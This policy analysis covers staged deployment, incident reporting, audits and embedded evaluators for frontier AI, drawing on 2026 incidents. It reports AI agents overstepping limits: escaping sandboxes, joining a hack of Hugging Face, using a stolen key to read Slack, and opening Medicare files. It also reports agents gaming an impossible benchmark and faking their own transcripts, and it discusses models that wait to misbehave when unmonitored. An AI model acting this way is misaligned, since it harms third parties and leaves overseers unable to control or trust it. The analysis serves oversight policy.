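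OpenAI simulated 54,218 employee tasks with GPT-6 Astra and saw no action at its highest severity level, which means behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.0055%, or about 550 cases in 10 million tasks. The simulation also produced 34 serious flags, one level down, which would scale to about 6,300 in 10 million. In one of those cases, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

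The bound also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. If it catches only half, a clean record of 10,000 tasks bounds the failure rate at 0.06% instead of 0.03%. This matters for Astra because its written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

### When behavior changes as access widens

The rule of three holds only if the failure rate stays the same from one stage to the next. Customers bring different tasks than employees do, and OpenAI treats its simulation as evidence about internal use more than about external use. Tasks may also get longer. The long-horizon model needed an hour to find the hole in its sandbox, so ten-minute sessions would have produced a clean record no matter how many were run. A clean record doesn't carry over to a new model either. Four months after Ellis reported tens of millions of sessions, a newer OpenAI model breached Hugging Face.

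The early stages of deployment could miss a misaligned model that waits for an opportunity. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it can act without a monitor, and that it gets that chance in one task in a million. The first 10,000 tasks would have a 1% chance of including even one such task, but 10 million tasks would include about ten. A more capable model might also work out which stage it is in and hold back until general access, in which case its clean record would be no evidence of alignment.

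None of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 appears to involve a model that had been waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The models seem to have acted recklessly to get past immediate obstacles. This is somewhat reassuring, but the disclosures can't rule out a model that is still waiting, because it would not yet have caused an incident.

A license can reduce the problem by counting only tasks in which the model had the access it will get at the next stage. If customers will let the model send payments, 10,000 tasks without payment access should not count. The model then has its first chances to misuse that access while few people are exposed, but this won't help if it can tell that someone is watching.

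### Learning from small failures

There is a strong case for finding ordinary faults through limited deployment. A small group of employees noticed the long-horizon model's persistence, which no test suite had caught. If a failure costs $10,000 and happens in 0.03% of tasks, the developer can expect to lose $30,000 over 10,000 tasks, compared with $30 million over 10 million.

By the same arithmetic, staged deployment is a poor safeguard when a single failure is enormous. If each failure cost $10 billion, failures at that rate would cost an expected $30 billion in the first 10,000 tasks. Some effects also can't be undone, even when the developer reacts fast. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The method was a harmless training trick, and the outcome would have been much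 worse if the model had posted a working cyberattack.

People who expect AI to improve gradually tend to think that small failures will give warning of large ones. Fortune (2025) reported on a dispute over an OpenAI post that described progress toward human-level AI as continuous rather than a sudden leap, and emphasized releasing systems step by step to learn from them. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, argued that the post subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

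A license can resolve Brundage's worry about the burden of proof by keeping a model at its stage until the developer shows that it should advance. But the first large failure may still come without warning. Before a model's first task with powers that could cause irreversible harm, such as control over a biology laboratory, the developer should have to make a safety case, because a rule that took effect only after an incident would come too late.

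### When stages filter out misaligned models

Staged deployment filters out some misaligned models if they misbehave more often than aligned ones while access is still narrow, and if that misbehavior stops them from advancing. Suppose again that 70% of candidate models are aligned, and that 95% of aligned models get through a 10,000-task stage without a serious incident. A reckless model that causes a serious incident in 0.03% of tasks gets through about 5% of the time. If every misaligned model is reckless, about 98% of the models that advance are aligned. If half of the misaligned models wait for wider access before misbehaving, and so get through as often as aligned ones, the share falls to about 82%. If all of them wait, it stays at 70%.

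If a misaligned model waits to misbehave, or if the developer responds to a bad result by adding a monitor and continuing the rollout, the duty to deploy in stages limits harm but does not improve the model. Limiting harm is still useful, because a fault that appears among 200 customers does less damage than one that appears among 200 million. The duty can also improve the model, but only if the developer uses what it learned to fix the cause before widening access.

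Releasing a model's weights ends staged deployment, because the developer can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the model, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it to drop its refusals. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report, but the developer may publish that report at the same time as the weights. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting in concert with them, so it would not apply to someone unconnected to them who had downloaded a copy. S. 5616 counts open release as deployment but requires the same evaluation for it as for access through the developer's servers.

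Licensing requirements should be strictest for the public release of a model's weights. A year of good behavior under monitoring and safeguards is weak evidence of how the model will behave without them. The developer should have to show that the model's risks would be acceptable with no safeguards, after hostile retraining, and even if the model is misaligned. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems would fail this requirement even if it had a clean record.

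## Incident reporting and investigation

When a model does something dangerous, its developer is usually the first, and sometimes the only one, to find out. An incident-reporting duty requires the developer to tell the government, so that officials can restrict the model and other companies can check theirs for the same fault. California's duty took effect in January 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with reporting laws. No federal law requires these reports.

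### Which events count

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, they are:

1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
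4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behavior don't count.

The first three categories of reportable incident require actual harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights, however capable the model, unless people got hurt or the damage became catastrophic. Lawmakers narrowed some of the categories this way while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

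The fourth is the only one aimed at alignment, and it requires no injury. But the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. If a model disables its monitor to finish a coding task faster, the developer can argue that this has nothing to do with mass casualties.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act that Rep. Trahan's office published has the same four categories but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. It doesn't define loss of control, and S. 2938 defines it so broadly that a chatbot answering in the wrong language would qualify. A workable definition might cover a model that acts on a system, account or file outside its assignment, or that keeps going after someone tries to stop it.

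New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The EU code of practice covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The code has no separate category for a model that deceives its developer.

Incident reporting provisions mostly leave out near misses. Only S. 2938 counts an attempt as an incident, but the bill doesn't require anyone to report incidents. The EU code expects companies to include related near misses when they report a serious incident, but not to report near misses alone. This is unfortunate because an attempt that a monitor blocks provides evidence about the model's aims without causing harm.

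A small office could probably read a developer's near-miss reports, despite the common worry that there would be too many. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day, many of them from red-teaming. Officials would have even less to read if developers submitted a quarterly summary with full accounts of only the worst cases.

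Events inside the company count as incidents in California and under the FRONTIER Act. Both require the report to state whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| Text | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report | Covers a model that deceives its developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
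| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A state office for frontier AI | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company learns that its model was involved | EU AI Office | Not as a category |
| S. 2938 | None | — | Nobody | Defined, but no duty to report it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes, on the same terms as SB 53 |

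SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. SB 53 counts from discovery, so a company that rarely searches its logs can discover an incident late and still report it on time. A "reasonable belief" standard starts the reporting period sooner, since a company can have good grounds for suspicion weeks before it confirms anything. A license could start the period even earlier, at the first alert that a competent reviewer would have followed up. Officials could then check whether a report was on time by comparing its date with the alert log.

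Under SB 53, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether internal use was involved, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a fix. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same list, although the Commerce Department could add to it by regulation. The EU code is much better because it calls for a root-cause analysis, regular updates while the incident is unresolved, and a final report afterwards.

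The public learns little from incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar one from 2028. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a summary that nobody can trace to a company will probably be too vague to learn from. Publishing the cause of each incident after a delay, without the details an attacker could use, would be more useful.

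Employees who want to report an incident have uneven protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, explains that the law protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors, outside auditors and most other engineers. Her list of the incidents these provisions cover also omits deception by a model.

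LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company that breaks the reporting rules violates California law, which triggers whistleblower protections. An engineer who reveals an illegally hidden incident may therefore be protected. But a narrow definition of "incident" narrows this protection, because a company breaks no reporting rule when it withholds an incident below the threshold, and an engineer who describes that incident may be unprotected.

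### What California has received

No official count of reports has appeared. The first summary is due January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a State of California register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

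At the same hearing, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

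The official's reading is defensible but not obviously right. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. The agents tampered with records of their own activity, and the exception for tests doesn't clearly cover this, since OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and not trying to elicit deception. The case for not reporting depends on whether the tampering showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable. An official could have settled the question by requiring a report first and deciding afterwards how serious the event was.

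OpenAI has asked California to broaden its law by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi et al. (2026), says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. On November 18, the state published legislative recommendations covering ongoing oversight and emergency response (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

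### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests on several models, including an unreleased research model known for its persistence. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but hundreds got out and broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the intrusion, told law enforcement and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had been investigating for several days when OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

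OpenAI could have known much earlier. Its technical report traced the behavior to its research environment more than two months before the breach, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models escaping their test environments, or failed to act on them. Under a 72-hour reporting rule, OpenAI's July 21 announcement looks prompt if the 72 hours began on July 20, but it was weeks late if the earlier signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

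The best account of what the agents were doing comes from outside investigators. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning included, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26 and reported that:

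- About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many had received tasks that, through a fault in the benchmark, were impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.
- One agent became an organizer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.
- Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.
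- Agents researched how to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful fakery, all of it small in scale.

Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers wanted the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems, while METR could also read their reasoning. A developer needs to know the motive to remove the cause of the behavior from training, so a license should require developers to give investigators records of the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

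OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. The investigators also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, though METR says it noted every important omission. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

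METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back can't be as blunt as one with a legal right to enter.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

Most of the changes OpenAI announced after the attack concern security. According to IBTimes UK, it said it was using more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, tightening controls on weights and monitoring more. These measures limit harm, but the safety reviews during training and the alignment tests that OpenAI also introduced could do more, because a bad result can stop a model from advancing.

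The models themselves show some sign of change, since GPT-6 Astra did not attack the planted target that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, often attacked. But nobody outside OpenAI has shown which training change produced the improvement, and AISI's test gave evidence against one.

The security changes did not fully work either. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that on September 20 an agent in a training run escaped its closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are accurate, OpenAI had become faster at detecting incidents than at stopping them.

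### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. By then, OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach and published a long technical report about that breach.

The table compares those 84 days with each deadline. The third column shows how late the notice would have been if the deadlines ran from the event, though none of them do. The last column gives the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the access and still been on time with its September 10 notice.

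| Rule | Would the event count? | Days late, counting from June 18 | Latest discovery date to be on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, 15 days | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | 69 | August 26 |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason | 81 | September 7 |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the breach was serious enough | 79 | September 5 |
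| FRONTIER Act, 72 hours | Probably, as a loss of control | 81 | September 7 |
| S. 2938, no deadline | Yes, but with no duty to report it | — | — |

Only the first and third rules were in effect at the time, since the RAISE Act had not taken effect and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It is doubtful whether the EU code applies to an agent that opened files in Australia from an American laboratory.

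A deadline that runs from discovery depends on a date that outsiders can't check without the company's logs. If OpenAI found the access on August 1, during the searches that followed the July breach, the delay would be 40 days, missing California's deadline by 25 days and a 72-hour deadline by 37. If OpenAI found it on September 8, it would have met every deadline in the table, although the files had been open to its agent 82 days earlier. Drafters could close this gap by also requiring developers to search the logs of any agent with internet access within, say, two weeks of each run.

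None of these duties would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to regulators in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington, so the owner of the files would find out only if officials or the company told them. A license should include a separate duty to tell the victim, probably within 72 hours, because the victim can check for damage and fix the vulnerability. Data breach laws may already require this in some countries, but a drafter shouldn't count on them.

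### How a report could improve a model

An incident report could have a model effect if someone uses it to find the cause and then changes the training, at that company or at others. Suppose again that 30% of models are misaligned, and that a quarter of those have a training fault that another developer has already found in its own models. If every company learned of these faults and fixed them, the aligned share would rise from 70% to 77.5%. If only a third of the faults appeared in reports, it would rise to 72.5%.

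The figure of a third is plausible. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and many may have been minor, but researchers elsewhere could learn only from the ones they heard about.

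The US texts also don't require anyone to investigate. METR has argued that after serious misbehavior, independent researchers should examine whether the misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Publishing the basic facts early and the cause later would fit that schedule.

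Without a duty to find and fix the cause of an incident, a company under pressure to ship can more easily add a monitor that blocks the behavior it saw than fix the model. This stops the incident from recurring but leaves the model unchanged. A license could treat a serious incident like a failed red-teaming test, requiring the developer to report the cause and the fix and then undergo new tests.

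Developers also share information unevenly. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to national-security and public-safety risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It might not cover a finding that a certain kind of unsolvable training task teaches models to cheat, and a developer could also have commercial reasons to keep such a finding private. An authority that receives reports from every developer could pass the finding on without naming its source.

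Some companies do learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face because the attack was too public to keep quiet. After that disclosure, Anthropic looked for breaches in its own tests and found some. This is about the best evidence so far that disclosure by one frontier developer changes what another does, although Anthropic first found a fault in its test environments.

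### What aviation reporting shows

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, cited aviation as a precedent for incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

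The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, and in 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The program now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

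American airlines have become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much of that comes from incident reporting. Over the same years, airlines installed systems that warn pilots of rising ground and trained crews in much better simulators. The reports themselves can't be used to settle the question because they are voluntary, so a rise in reports about one runway may mean more danger or just more pilots choosing to file them.

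A 2016 study by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of danger. The study concerns airlines' learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence for NASA's program.

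The result suggests that AI companies will react to something like the Hugging Face attack whatever the law requires. The duty to investigate matters more for events that attract little attention, such as a model evading a scanner without doing damage. The current definitions leave out these events.

Two features of the aviation program would transfer well to a license. The office that receives reports could be separate from the one that grants and withdraws licenses. A developer that reports an incident promptly could also be spared a fine for it, though it could still be fined for hiding one. Some consequences should remain even for prompt reports. For example, a model reported to have schemed against its developer should not be released.

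The comparison with aviation is limited because NASA receives reports from thousands of pilots, mechanics and controllers, each of whom can describe a mistake without the airline's permission. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and a misaligned model that hides its conduct won't report it. In the July tests, agents faked parts of their transcripts, the records an investigator would start from. Better monitoring will therefore tend to raise the number of reported incidents, and officials who treat a low count as a sign of safety will favor the companies that monitor least carefully.

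## Audits, inspections and penalties

Incident reports alone aren't enough, so someone outside the company has to check what it did. Penalties also have to be large enough that complying is cheaper. Current US proposals mostly leave the checking to private organizations that the developer hires. The usual fine in these proposals is less than the largest developers' revenue over ten minutes.

### Licensing the auditors instead of the developers

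The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. Under the July text that Rep. Trahan's office published, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations, and each very large developer would have to hire one. Applicants for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering their methods, their staff and how they will check that developers fix problems.

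The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This is a good incentive, because an organization that approves a model without checking it properly risks its own business. The incentive is weaker for alignment, since nobody has a reason to re-examine the approval of a misaligned model that behaves well.

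The developer chooses and pays the licensed verification organization. The bill bans result-based fees for the separate yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its safety framework, but it leaves verification organizations' conflicts of interest to regulations. Even with a flat fee, a developer that disliked a report could hire a different organization next time.

The organizations would have broad access to unredacted records, systems and staff. A developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the organization must describe any important limit in its report. The yearly auditors have weaker access rights. A developer may restrict their note-taking and copying, which would make it hard for them to prove later what they saw.

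At least every six months, the organization sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the organization then has a week to judge whether the proposed fixes are enough. But no clause plainly requires the developer to make them. The regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so officials could add that duty, but it belongs in the statute.

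The organizations would apply the bill's benefit-over-risk benchmark, which allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could have up to a 2% chance of causing one, and a model with $100 billion in expected benefits up to a 10% chance. The bill doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefits counts, and the developer will usually have the most detailed one.

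If an organization determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the organization makes that determination, so the deadline doesn't apply while it is still deciding. The referral doesn't stop the model, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. After an order, the developer can request a hearing and get a decision within 30 days of the request.

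An emergency order also covers models that the developer makes by modifying the suspended model or later trains largely on its outputs. This is useful for alignment, because a developer could otherwise retrain the model until it stopped failing and release it under a new name. Most findings of misalignment would never lead to an order, though. If a model lies to its testers in 1% of runs, that is a good reason to delay its release, but it is hard to call it a present threat to 50 lives.

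Developers would not have to hire an organization until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first license came six months after the regulations, developers would have until January 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed an organization, developers would never have to hire one. That could happen because an applicant's plan must be "adequate to ensure" acceptable safeguards, and nobody can honestly promise that a plan will ensure them against loss of control.

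OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

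Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

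Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too generous because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can inspect and publish, which is very valuable, but it can't order changes.

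In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because reading its internal documents would use up most of their time. He is probably right that they can't review everything. But three outside investigators learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days, so a small team can be useful if it chooses where to look.

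OpenAI's terms are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it.
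- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will analyze them during training. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than an auditor.

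Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods in its assessment of OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons, but it agreed not to do so just because the information is unflattering. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.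 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of what Altman promised.

He seems right about the promise. An approved list is a serious limit, because managers may leave off the employee who knows about a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization could ask to see any staff it reasonably needed, so OpenAI's list would probably not comply.

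Evaluators who watch training could affect the model, since the developer can still change the run. Anthropic and OpenAI are not obliged to act on what the evaluators report.

### Government inspectors, state audits and the accord

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner can do about a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government inspectors | The authority | Whatever the license allows, including stopping a model | None stationed at US AI companies |
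| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Report it, and refer imminent catastrophic risks | Bill under revision |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish it, with narrow redactions | METR working since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Publish it, within agreed limits | Four pilots announced |

Inspectors who work for the authority are the only ones in the table whom the developer can't choose. The drafter could also give them legal powers of entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant when an employer turns them away. A license can require consent to unannounced visits, which should avoid most of that problem. Staffing would be difficult because the government would compete with the companies for the same small group of specialists.

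Illinois's yearly independent audits begin in 2028. Because a company can plan two major releases a month apart, one audit might cover several models that are already on sale. If Congress passed the July bill, the audits might never happen in their present form, since Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill was meant to override. Her November redraft would probably not override it.

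The White House accord of September 29 commits its six signatories to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in their program announcements, so it may have had some influence. But a company that dropped its evaluators would break only a promise, and the accord doesn't define how much access an evaluator needs.

### What other industries show about auditors and inspectors

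The best evidence on who should hire the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

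1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers measured a sample of the same chimneys again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Because the changes were introduced together, it is hard to know which mattered most.

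A license could copy the first two changes directly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has neither, and its system of developers choosing and paying their own verifiers resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. The third change transfers only partly. An engineer can check a pollution reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but no comparable instrument measures alignment. An authority can recheck facts, such as whether a grader saw the model's reasoning or whether a reported pass rate holds up when someone reruns the test. For alignment, the nearest substitute is to use models with planted faults.

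US hospitals can qualify for Medicare payments through a state inspection or by paying for private accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 hospitals using records of about 4.2 million older patients. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference the researchers did not count as statistically significant. Among surgical patients, 2.4% died within 30 days at both types of hospital.

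All of these hospitals faced some kind of check, so the study can't show whether checks help. The hospitals also weren't assigned at random. Still, the study gives no sign that private accreditors do much better than state inspectors, which weakens the quality argument for private verifiers.

California's workplace inspections are better evidence that checking can change outcomes. The state's safety agency picks some employers in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

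If inspections cut the share of misaligned models by the same proportion, 30% would become about 27%. Even that may be optimistic, because workplace inspectors know what causes injuries, such as a saw without a guard, and how to prevent them. Nobody has a comparable list of causes and remedies for misalignment. Inspectors could start with the closest equivalents, which are flawed training tasks that reward cheating and graders that see a model's reasoning.

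In a later Gujarat experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at some plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on visits that officials had chosen. An AI authority should probably make some visits at random, so that no company can assume it won't be inspected, and choose the rest based on warning signs such as an unusually low number of alerts.

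### Checklists and compulsory plans

Process rules that prescribe a procedure have a mixed record. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Surgical teams had to confirm aloud points such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of about 4,000 after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

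Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists and report how often they used them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The 30-day death rate fell from 0.71% before adoption to 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The hospitals reported almost universal use of the checklist.

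The results may differ partly because Ontario's hospitals started with fewer deaths, and partly because the first study had no control group, so some of its improvement may have had other causes. The Ontario data also don't rule out a drop of up to 20% in the odds of death. But a likely explanation is that surgical teams can tick the boxes on a checklist without having the conversation it calls for. AI developers can likewise complete a safety case without doing the analysis behind it, and an authority that counts completed documents would then see near-perfect compliance.

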